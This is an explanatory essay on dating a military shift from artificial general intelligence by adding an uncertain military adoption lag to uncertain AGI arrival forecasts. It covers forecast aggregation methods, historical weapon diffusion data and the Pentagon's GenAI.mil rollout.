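# Combining uncertain AGI arrival dates with uncertain military adoption lags

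## What has to be added to an AGI date to date a military shift?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the work people do, at least as well as they do it. Forecasters publish estimates of when such a system will first exist, but military planners need to know when it would change the likely outcome of a war between great powers. This would happen later, because armed forces have to obtain a new technology, learn to use it and reorganise around it before it changes much. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how long these steps would then take. Combining the two uncertainties takes only elementary probability, and most of the difficulty is in defining what each number measures.

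*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. However, major US weapon programmes now take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor.

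Adding the 12-year average for weapon programmes to an AGI date of 2027 gives 2039, but both numbers are uncertain. Forecasters give AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, which leaves a 35–65% chance of 2028 or later. Weapon programmes also vary widely around the 12-year average. A general staff could start using a new AI model within weeks of its release, or own it for decades without changing how it fights.

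### Three stages

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three stages that people often conflate. *Capability existence* begins when a system first has the capability, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* begins when people have built the capability into widely used products or workflows, before it has broad effects on society. *Societal transformation* begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a large scale. A change in the military balance belongs to this last stage.

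In their example, a researcher predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be correct, because computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast its consequences. Together the two dates imply a gap of at least 15 years, and any argument between the researcher and the economist should be about that gap. Likewise, an AI engineer who expects AGI very soon and an admiral who expects naval warfare to look familiar in 2040 may both be correct.

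Separating the stages doesn't resolve every dispute, because Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. History doesn't settle how long the gaps last either. Factories in the United States took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the historical gaps will hold, because a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own rollout. The gap is therefore uncertain too and needs its own forecast.

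### Arrival date, adoption lag, shift date

Three symbols keep the quantities apart. The *arrival date*, T, is the year in which an AI system meeting a stated definition of AGI first exists. The *adoption lag*, L, is the number of years from arrival until armed forces use the capability widely enough to change the military balance. The *shift date*, S, is the year in which the balance changes because of the capability. By definition,

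S = T + L.

The date of a military shift is the AGI arrival date, T, plus the military adoption lag, L. If AGI arrives in 2027 and the lag is 5 years, the shift comes in 2032. The equation is true by definition, so only T and L are open to dispute.

The AGI date T and the lag L need to use the same definition of AGI. Sarma and colleagues define AGI, roughly, as a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. Lifland and colleagues set a higher bar, a system that beats top experts at virtually everything. Any system that clears the higher bar also clears the lower one, so the lower bar gives an earlier T. It also gives a longer L, because the year in which war changes stays about the same. Adding a lag measured from the lower bar to a date based on the higher bar therefore counts the years between the two thresholds twice. This mistake is easy to make because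 authors in this field rarely share a definition. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), for example, each contributor used their own definition because the editors had not asked for a common one.

L starts when AGI exists, whereas GAO measures from the start of a weapon programme. L therefore includes any time when the armed forces don't know about the system or its developer holds it back for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons. Armed forces can also acquire computers, clean up their data and rewrite procedures before AGI arrives, and work they finish by then does not count towards L.

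### What counts as a shift

A shift in the military balance, in the sense used for S, happens when fielded forces using the capability would change the result that well-informed analysts expect from a major war between the main rivals. The war doesn't have to take place. A laboratory demonstration, a signed contract or a trial in one unit is not enough.

Specialists already discuss the balance between the United States and China this way. In Brookings' *Who holds the advantage?* (2026), three of them agreed that the balance can be assessed only domain by domain and for a particular kind of fight, but they reached different conclusions. Bruce Jones gave China the upper hand in surface naval warfare and air defence inside the First Island Chain, the line of islands off the Chinese coast. Michael O'Hanlon judged that overall China is not even close to parity, though he regards the outcome of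 a blockade as too close to call. It would count as a shift if one side then fielded AGI in its submarines, logistics and air defences, and analysts who had thought the blockade too close to call now expected that side to win. All three also stressed that capabilities alone would not decide a war, since geography, allies and combat experience also matter.

Experts disagree about the military balance even when they can count the ships and missiles, so they are unlikely to agree on the exact year in which software changed it. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and different parties are likely to reach different conclusions about its effect on the balance of power. The shift would probably take several years, and historians would go on disputing its timing, although S represents it as a single year.

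There is also a serious argument that the lag could be very long. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) argues that a military with AGI would still be some way from a battlefield advantage. Competent opponents avoid predictable behaviour, so even a perfect strategist loses a good part of the time. Any system that gives one side an edge becomes the other side's main target, as when drones in Ukraine prompted jamming and netting. A military using AGI would therefore have to keep replacing the platforms that carry it, and the rate of resupply would limit its effect. Nuclear weapons would also rule out direct attacks on a nuclear power's core interests.

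The points about resupply and countermeasures look strong, since they don't depend on how clever the AI is. Weisiger's expectation that a military AGI would have exploitable blind spots is weaker, because he extrapolates it from the lapses of 2025 AI systems. He also allows that superhuman speed, such as in drone swarms, would be a significant advantage to whoever could deploy it. His essay supports a wide range for L, with some chance that the lag never ends.

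S leaves out two important kinds of event. First, AI short of AGI may shift the military balance earlier; Weisiger thinks many of the benefits of speed will be available well before AGI. Second, governments may act on a shift that hasn't happened. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, so fear of a rival's coming breakthrough could prompt a preventive attack. Such a crisis could come before S, or even before T.

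### The parts and the sum

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a forecast that combines a probability distribution for the arrival of AGI with one for the military adoption lag to produce a distribution for the date of the shift. Several works come close in different ways.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), another RAND study, is the nearest in method. It models two rival blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, deployment and hardware. A Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values for the uncertain inputs and counts the outcomes, shows when the follower catches up and when the leader pulls away for good. But the outcome is a gap in income, and the model includes no arrival date and no armed forces. It also assumes that AGI systems can be reliably deployed, which leaves out one possible cause of a long military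 lag. Sytsma presents the results as patterns under idealised conditions, not as precise forecasts.

Surveys and forecasting platforms tend to fix either the year or the lag in advance. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* collected 362 responses for the Council on Foreign Relations between April and June 2026. It asked how concentrated frontier AI would be by 2035 and how coherent its governance would be. Some 46% of respondents expected two or three actors to hold the capability and 54% expected dozens. Those answers describe 2035 with or without AGI, so they can't be used to date any event. A Metaculus question by will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?*, fixes the lag instead and measures it from AGI's arrival, as L is measured. In late 2025, 59 forecasters put the chance at 6%. The question doesn't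 cover rival states.

Other authors describe parts of this gap but do not combine them into an estimate of when a military shift would occur. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), draws on interviews with senior national security figures, who often described adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared the armed forces to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". Pruet and colleagues avoid predictions about timelines, and they leave open the question of when AI will speed up militarily significant science, which would determine when the strategic balance shifts. Sarma and colleagues report that the field has no models with validated parameters that lead from technical capability to societal transformation, and they leave comparisons between nations out of scope.

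### A running example

The example below shows how the sum works. Its invented numbers are easy to check by hand and are not anyone's forecast.

| Arrival date T | Probability | Probability of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40% | 40% |
| 2030 | 30% | 70% |
| 2035 | 20% | 90% |
| 2045 | 10% | 100% |

| Adoption lag L | Probability | Probability of a lag no longer than this |
|---|---|---|
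| 2 years | 30% | 30% |
| 5 years | 40% | 70% |
| 12 years | 20% | 90% |
| 30 years | 10% | 100% |

Each table shows a *probability distribution*, which lists the possible values of an uncertain quantity and the probability of each. For T, 2027 has a probability of 40%, 2030 has 30%, and the probabilities of all the values add up to 100%. The right-hand column shows the *cumulative probability*, the chance that the quantity is no greater than a given value. The chance of AGI by 2030 is therefore 40% + 30% = 70%.

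The *median* is the value with a 50% chance of being exceeded. With only four possible years, no value splits the odds exactly, so the convention is to take the first one at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. The median is therefore 2030 for T and 5 years for L. A *percentile* extends this to other probabilities. The 90th percentile, which has a 10% chance of being exceeded, is 2035 for T and 12 years for L.

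The *mean* is the average of the values, each weighted by its probability. For T it is

0.4 × 2027 + 0.3 × 2030 + 0.2 × 2035 + 0.1 × 2045 = 2031.3,

and for L it is

0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.1 × 30 = 8 years.

Both means are higher than the medians because each distribution has a few late or slow cases and no comparable early or fast ones. The 30-year lag has only a one-in-ten chance but contributes 3 of the 8 years in the mean lag.

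The single most likely value of T, its *mode*, is 2027, three years before the median. Real forecasts show the same pattern. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025), their month-by-month scenario of rapid AI progress, to clarify that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published and that their medians were somewhat later. Anyone who took the year in the title as a median would have started counting the military adoption lag too early.

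The example gives no probability to AGI never arriving or to armed forces never adopting it, though a real forecaster might give some to each. Any row of one table can be combined with any row of the other, so a 2027 arrival can go with a lag of 2 years or of 30.

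## How do published AGI forecasts become a probability distribution?

The running example gives T as a table of four dates, but forecasters rarely publish anything so complete. Most give a median and one or two percentiles for a milestone of their own choosing, and these often depend on a condition that other people omit when they quote the date. To use these numbers as T, we have to check what they measure, fit a distribution to them, and account for the cases the condition excludes.

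### The forecasts

The AI Futures Project forecasts a series of increasingly advanced milestones. The first is an *Automated Coder*, an AI so valuable for coding that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than do without it. Next is a *superhuman AI researcher*, which would let the company dismiss its human researchers too. *Top-expert-dominating AI*, which the group treats as AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

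In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again.

The November update was a much larger change. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model settings had produced less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They base their 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher on several methods. Simple extrapolations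 put it between July 2027 and mid-2028, while their full model, restricted to the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%, as noted above.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the direction of this change but not its size. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Even without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

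Larger groups give later dates. Around the middle of 2026, before METR's estimate, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus had a median of November 2030 for the first "general AI system". According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median for the same question was 2033 in February. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a median date of 2050 if it arrives by then. The corresponding date for superforecasters was 2047.

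| Forecast in 2026 | Milestone | Early percentile | Median | Late percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August | Automated Coder | Jan 2027 (10th) | Nov 2027 | Apr 2030 (90th) |
| Halstead, August | Automated Coder | Jan 2027 (10th) | Jan 2029 | Jan 2050 (90th) |
| Lifland, August | Automated Coder | Jun 2027 (10th) | Jan 2030 | Oct 2070 (90th) |
| Metaculus, mid-year | "Weakly general" AI | Sep 2026 (25th) | Sep 2027 | Nov 2029 (75th) |
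| Metaculus, mid-year | General AI | Mar 2028 (25th) | Nov 2030 | Oct 2036 (75th) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring | AGI, if before 2100 | 2039 (25th) | 2050 | 2065 (75th) |

### Which milestone is T?

The forecast depends heavily on which milestone researchers are asked about. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked some of them when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. It asked others when machines could do the same for every *occupation*, and their combined forecast was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116.

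The survey's dates for tasks and for occupations are 69 years apart, though they should be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The gap is wider than the range any forecaster in the table above gives, including Lifland's 43 years. Only the survey's own uncertainty is comparable. In a reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) puts the combined forecast for tasks at 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110.

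Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. They suggest that thinking about particular jobs first may change people's expectations, or that the word "occupations" brings physical work to mind. Some respondents may also have estimated when AI would be adopted, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. If so, the 2116 date already includes part of an adoption lag, and adding L would count those years twice.

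The two large forecasts from 2026 raise a similar problem. The Metaculus question sets physical as well as mental tests. Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a single system that can pass a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. Longterm Wiki lists further criteria, including the ability to assemble a complicated model car. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is limited to occupations that are mainly non-physical, and requires a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every one of them.

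The question that includes a robot has a median about twenty years earlier than the Institute's, although one would expect the robot to make the date later. Part of the explanation may be that the Institute's AGI must be on commercial sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and convince a majority of the panel that it exists. Meeting these conditions could take a while after the first such system runs in a laboratory, and that delay is part of L as the first section defines it. The delay seems unlikely to account for all twenty years, so the two groups probably also disagree about AI.

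For a military forecast, the best match to T is either top-expert-dominating AI or the general AI of Metaculus. The Automated Coder has the most detailed published percentiles, but it comes before AGI, so anyone who uses it has to add the uncertain time from automated coding to AGI. Halstead, for example, took this time from the group's model, then capped it at two, five or ten years in some simulated futures and left it uncapped in others. He also gave a 25% chance to bottlenecks that would make it last at least six months.

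### From percentiles to a curve

A single published point, such as a 50% chance of AGI before 2028, is not enough to determine a probability curve. Two forecasters who agree on that point may reach 90% confidence at very different dates, one by 2029 and the other only by 2060, and a military planner would want to treat their forecasts very differently. Two points are enough to determine a simple curve, and a third shows whether that type of curve fits.

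A normal distribution, or bell curve, is unsuitable for AGI arrival dates because it is symmetrical, whereas AGI can't arrive before the present but can arrive very late. In the general AI forecast on Metaculus, the lower quartile is 2.6 years before the median and the upper quartile is 5.9 years after it. A normal distribution with the same median and the same distance between quartiles would put about 25% of the probability before mid-2026, when the forecasters gave their answers and no such system existed.

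A *lognormal* curve avoids this. It assumes that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the wait is, for example, as likely to be less than half the median as more than double it. Fitting one to the Metaculus dates takes four steps.

1. Turn the dates into waits from mid-2026. The quartiles and median become 1.73, 4.35 and 10.3 years. The median is 2.5 times the lower quartile and the upper quartile is 2.4 times the median, so the waits are nearly symmetrical as multiples, and a lognormal should fit well.
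2. Take natural logarithms, which gives 0.55, 1.47 and 2.33.
3. Find the spread. In any bell curve the quartiles lie 0.674 standard deviations from the centre. Here they lie 0.92 and 0.86 from it, or 0.89 on average, so the standard deviation is 0.89 / 0.674 = 1.32.
4. Read off any other date. The end of 2027 is a wait of 1.5 years, whose logarithm is 0.41. That is (0.41 − 1.47) / 1.32 = −0.80 standard deviations from the centre, and a standard normal table gives a 21% chance of a value that low or lower.

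The same calculation gives 51% by the end of 2030, 72% by the end of 2035 and 87% by the end of 2045. Subtracting each figure from the next gives a table like the one in the running example: 21% up to the end of 2027, 30% for 2028–2030, 21% for 2031–2035, 15% for 2036–2045 and 13% later. The example's invented table puts 40% on 2027, a more aggressive timeline than this crowd forecast in mid-2026.

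The quartiles don't determine the far end of the curve, so it is worth checking. In 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of July 2032, quartiles of November 2027 and December 2041, and a 1.4% chance of a date after 2199. A lognormal through the median and quartiles puts roughly 1% after 2199, close to the forecast's 1.4%.

A curve fitted to two published percentiles can be decades off at a third. Lifland's August forecast for the Automated Coder has a 10th percentile of June 2027, a median of January 2030 and a 90th percentile of October 2070. A normal distribution fitted to the first two has its 90th percentile in 2032, and a lognormal has it around 2041.

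A *mixture*, which is a weighted sum of several curves, can reach that far. It suits a forecaster who considers more than one scenario. Here one scenario might be that current trends continue and the other that they stall. A mixture with 75% of its weight on a lognormal with a median at the end of 2028 (standard deviation 0.92 on the log scale) and 25% on one with a median around 2062 (standard deviation 0.80) passes through all three of Lifland's dates. Other mixtures would too, and this one is an illustration, not a reconstruction of his reasoning.

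Published forecasts do contain mixtures. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by three methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers, on AI companies' revenue and on the length of coding task that AI can complete. Each author then weighted the three to get a single curve. The authors also adjusted the results by hand. For Halstead, the model gave a 70% chance of arrival by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. Most of the long tail comes from this kind of judgement, so a 90th percentile of 2050 or 2070 is not a measurement.

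Grace and colleagues fitted a *gamma* curve, another skewed shape, to each respondent's answers in the 2023 survey. Adamczewski objects that a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers and so can't, in general, pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. But when he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed. The choice of curve matters much more for one forecaster with a distant 90th percentile than for an average over hundreds of people.

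### AGI that never comes, or comes late on purpose

The curves so far all reach 100% eventually. To allow for AGI that never arrives, choose a probability q for "never" and multiply the whole cumulative curve by what remains:

chance of AGI by year t = (1 − q) × chance by year t if it ever arrives.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives its experts' chance of AGI before 2100, which is 80%, and percentiles for the arrival date if AGI comes by then. Multiplying each conditional percentile by 80% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 25%), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall median is about 2057 rather than 2050, because it falls where the conditional curve reaches 50 / 80 = 62.5%, halfway between its median and its upper quartile. These figures are approximate because the 80% and the dates are separate medians over the panel and may come from different people. The other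 20% covers AGI after 2100 and AGI that the panel fails to agree on, as well as AGI never arriving.

If AGI has a nonzero probability q of never arriving, its arrival date has no finite mean. The median is still a date as long as q is below 50%, but the 90th percentile is "never" if q is above 10%.

Forecasts need a different correction for deliberate delay. In August the AI Futures Project decided to forecast what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its forecasters had been unclear about this before and had made different assumptions. The November figures likewise assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. To allow for one, a reader has to estimate its probability and guess its effect on the arrival date.

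If the chance of AGI before 2028 is 50%, the middle of the group's range, and there is an illustrative 20% chance of a pause long enough to rule out arrival before 2028, the chance falls to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 0% = 40%. The calculation for later years is the same, except that the 20% branch uses the original curve moved later by the length of the pause.

Metaculus forecasts don't need this correction, because the question asks when the system will be announced, so forecasters should already have allowed for pauses. In the 2023 survey, the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major negative disruption, but the question about occupations did not.

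### Merging forecasters who disagree

Once several forecasts refer to the same milestone and conditions, there are two obvious ways to combine them, which can give very different results. One is to pick a year and average the forecasters' probabilities of arrival by then. The other is to pick a percentile and average the years the forecasters give for it.

Two hypothetical forecasters, Early and Late, are each certain that AGI will arrive within a particular period, and each considers every moment in that period equally likely. Early's period runs from the start of 2027 to the start of 2031, with a median of 2029. Late's runs from 2040 to 2060, with a median of 2050.

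| Chance of AGI by the start of | 2029 | 2031 | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Late | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Average of the probabilities | 25% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Average of the percentiles | 0% | 0% | 54% | 100% | 100% |

Averaging the two forecasters' probabilities keeps both opinions, with half the probability between 2027 and 2031, half after 2040 and none in between. Averaging their percentiles moves the earliest possible date to mid-2033 (halfway between 2027 and 2040), the median to mid-2039 and the latest date to mid-2045. The median then falls in a year that both forecasters had ruled out, and the years from 2027 to 2031, when Early is certain AGI will arrive, get no probability. A general staff asking whether it could face AGI by 2031 would get a probability of 50% from averaging the probabilities and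 0% from averaging the percentiles.

Both merged forecasts have a mean of 2039.5, but their spreads differ. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, gives the formula for the variance (the square of the standard deviation) when probabilities are averaged. With equal weights, it is the average of the forecasters' own variances plus the average squared distance of their means from the merged mean. Here that is 17.3 + 110.25 = 127.6, a standard deviation of 11.3 years. Most of the variance comes from the second term, which measures how much the forecasters disagree. Averaging the percentiles leaves that term out and gives a standard deviation of 3.5 years.

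The same thing happens with smoother curves. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) merges two bell curves with different centres. Averaging their probabilities produces two peaks, while averaging their percentiles always produces one peak, generally with thinner tails than either original curve.

If every forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that their 70% events happen about 70% of the time, averaging their probabilities gives a distribution that is too wide. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) therefore proposes a compromise between the two methods. But the extra width helps when individual forecasters are overconfident, as AI forecasters seem to be. One sign is that an outcome given a 4% chance happened within three months. AI forecasters also disagree about how the world works, such as whether AI will speed up its own development,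 and a single date in the middle doesn't represent that disagreement. So averaging probabilities seems the better choice for T.

Averaging percentiles also works badly when some answers are enormous. In the 2023 survey, the median answer for when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 years because a few people gave such answers. Adamczewski prefers the median of the respondents' curves, partly because it is the same whether taken over years or over probabilities, but he has very low confidence that this is an improvement. The median also produces a narrower forecast than averaging probabilities does, which is a drawback when the planner needs to see how much respondents disagree.

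The last step is to weight the forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to give the Forecasting Research Institute's estimates of 2047 and 2050 less weight than the size and expertise of its panel would suggest, but it doesn't justify finely tuned weights. *Forecast combinations* reports that a plain equal average often beats more sophisticated schemes, mainly because weights estimated from a short record add errors of their own, and 18 months is a short record for events that may be decades away.

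## How long do militaries take to adopt a new technology?

Forecasters publish estimates of AGI's arrival date (T) but almost none of the military adoption lag (L), so a distribution for L has to come from records of how quickly armed forces adopted other technologies. Three kinds of record are useful: the years in which states first used new weapons, the time American weapon programmes take to deliver, and the Pentagon's attempts to deploy new AI models within a month of release. The lags range from weeks to more than a decade, partly because each kind of record uses different start and end points.

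### Two centuries of new weapons

The Correlates of War project, which collects data on states and wars since 1816, now includes the year each state adopted each major type of weapon. Jacob Hariri and Asger Wingender of the University of Copenhagen compiled these dates. Their published paper, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026), covers 31 technologies in eight categories, from small arms to ballistic missiles. The figures on lags come from their earlier draft, *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (2025), which covered 29 technologies and left out ballistic missiles.

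In this data set, a state counts as adopting a weapon in the first year that its military or police have it as part of their armament. Prototypes and manufacturers' samples don't count. The adoption lag is the time from the weapon's first adoption anywhere in the world to its adoption by a given state. For example, France was the first to adopt artillery with a recoil mechanism, in 1898, and Germany followed in 1904, so Germany's lag was six years. France's lag is zero, regardless of how long its engineers and generals took to get the gun into service.

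For the leading states (Western Europe, Russia and the United States), the average lag is between five and ten years. Prussia and then Germany led for much of the 19th century and the United States for most of the 20th, so every leading state was often a follower, which lengthens the average. A state that was first to adopt half of its weapons and adopted the other half 15 years late would have an average lag of 7.5 years, although no single weapon had that lag.

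Adoption across states tends to follow an S-shaped curve. A few states adopt a weapon first, most others follow quickly once it has proved effective, and some adopt it late or never. Prussia's breech-loading rifle fired three to five times as fast as the muzzle-loaders of the day, and soldiers could reload it lying down, but only Prussia and a few of its allies used breech-loaders until Prussia beat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866. By 1870 only a few states were without them. Artillery with a recoil mechanism, early tanks and the first jet fighters spread less completely, and some states still had none of them fifty years after the first adoption. Hariri and Wingender suggest cost as one reason, since a small state can rely on allies or a remote location instead of buying the weapons.

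Hariri and Wingender's data record whether a state had a weapon, but not how many it had. They argue that this matters less than it may seem, because armed forces decide centrally and like standard equipment. Russia adopted a new rifle in 1891 and had made two million within five years, enough for every soldier. The Royal Navy ordered copper sheathing for its first large warships in 1779 and had coppered the whole fleet by 1786, when only 3% of the merchant ships on the Lloyd's register had it. But even in these cases, which Hariri and Wingender chose as examples of speed, five to seven years passed between the first order and use throughout the force.

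A more serious limitation for studying AGI is that the data set covers only lethal equipment. It leaves out radar, ships, military organisation and doctrine (the principles by which forces fight). Software that plans campaigns or finds targets would not appear in it.

### American weapon programmes

The GAO average of over 12 years comes from a review of 104 of the costliest US weapon programmes, many of which need more than a decade to deliver even an initial capability. GAO expects the average to rise, because several programmes have postponed intermediate milestones without moving their delivery dates. The average is therefore based partly on planned delivery dates that are probably too optimistic.

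The Pentagon also has a faster route for prototypes and equipment, the *middle tier of acquisition*, on which programmes should finish within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, however, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with immature technologies, and some have ended without producing anything that troops could use. GAO recommended that programmes start only with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

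An AGI model that already works in commercial use might count as mature, but a drone or submarine designed around it would not. GAO reviews the most expensive programmes, so its average is also probably longer than an ordinary purchase takes.

Militaries often miss their schedules for new technologies. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) lists psychological causes, such as the planning fallacy (people underestimate how long their own projects will take), and cultural ones, such as the US military's "can-do" ethos. Schedules also become unrealistic when services compete for money and programme managers present rosy projections to get it. Forecasters should therefore give more weight to how long earlier projects took than to the official schedule of the next one, including the schedule for AI, which is the most ambitious of all.

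### A new model within 30 days

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, ordered its AI office to arrange for the latest AI models to be in service within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. One project meant to carry out the memorandum's strategy is GenAI.mil, a platform launched in December 2025 to give three million military and civilian personnel access to commercial models. The memorandum calls for the platform to work at all classification levels.

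The monthly progress reports go to the Deputy Secretary, so the public evidence on the 30-day target consists of news about individual models. Google's Gemini was on GenAI.mil from the beginning, and its updates come closest to the target. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro became fully available in April, after several weeks of preview access. If a preview counts as deployment, the Pentagon may have met the target.

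The Pentagon clearly missed the target with ChatGPT. At the December launch of GenAI.mil, officials promised that other companies' models would soon follow, and OpenAI announced its part on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In mid-June, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported a new date. ChatGPT went live on 31 August, 203 days after the February announcement and, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026), after months of security testing. xAI's Grok joined the same day. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that both models were cleared only for unclassified work, though at the highest level of that category.

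These delays come partly from admitting a new supplier, which happens only once per supplier. Updates to ChatGPT may now go through faster, as Gemini's seem to. An AGI from a company already on the platform could reach users in weeks, while one from a new supplier might take most of a year.

Classified networks have their own suppliers and contracts. *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reached an agreement with Google in late April 2026 that allows Gemini in classified settings. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's models from these networks. It had designated the company a supply-chain risk around the end of February, after Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads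 off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by 10 September and that he expected the rest to follow that month. Replacing a model with approved rivals therefore took six or seven months when it was a priority. A federal judge ruled the designation illegal in late August, though a second case was still open in September. A similar legal dispute between the Pentagon and the company that first built AGI would also lengthen L.

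GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users at the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September, Graham (2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*) reported that more than 2 million people had used it in one week, about two-thirds of those entitled to. But the number of users is a weak measure of what they can do with it. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official could not connect GenAI.mil to other programs, build AI agents with it or use it inside an email inbox.

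This account comes from one anonymous official, and other reports on agents conflict with it. Nextgov/FCW reported in April that users had built more than 100,000 of them. The difference is probably that the platform's agents are assistants that stay inside it, while the official wanted agents that could act in other systems. If so, the armed forces got the models without much of what makes them useful, and user counts would not show this.

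### What each interval leaves out

| Evidence | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms technology data | First adoption by any state | First use by this state | 5–10 years on average for leading states |
| Major US programmes | Start of the programme | Delivery of a capability | Over 12 years on average |
| Middle tier programmes | Entry to the rapid pathway | End of the prototyping or fielding effort | 5 years intended |
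| 30-day order | Public release of a model | Deployment to users | 30 days intended, weeks to many months so far |
| Adoption lag L | First AGI exists | Armed forces use it widely enough to change the military balance | Unknown |

None of the first four intervals ends at the same point as L. A state can use a weapon for the first time long before most of its units have it, and units can have it long before they know how to fight with it. *New Precision Strike Weapons in the Russo-Ukrainian War* recounts that after machine guns and artillery had stopped infantry attacks early in the First World War, the armies on the Western Front needed several years to develop the combined-arms tactics that made offensives possible again. Those armies had every reason to hurry and could test new ideas in battle every week, advantages that a peacetime army lacks.

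The January memorandum sets a 30-day horizon for delivering a model, but its drafters expected AI to redefine military affairs "over the next decade". They expected this slower change even though the memorandum requires every service chief and combatant commander to appoint someone to develop tactics and AI together, and tells the department to redesign its ways of fighting as if current AI had existed when it first devised them.

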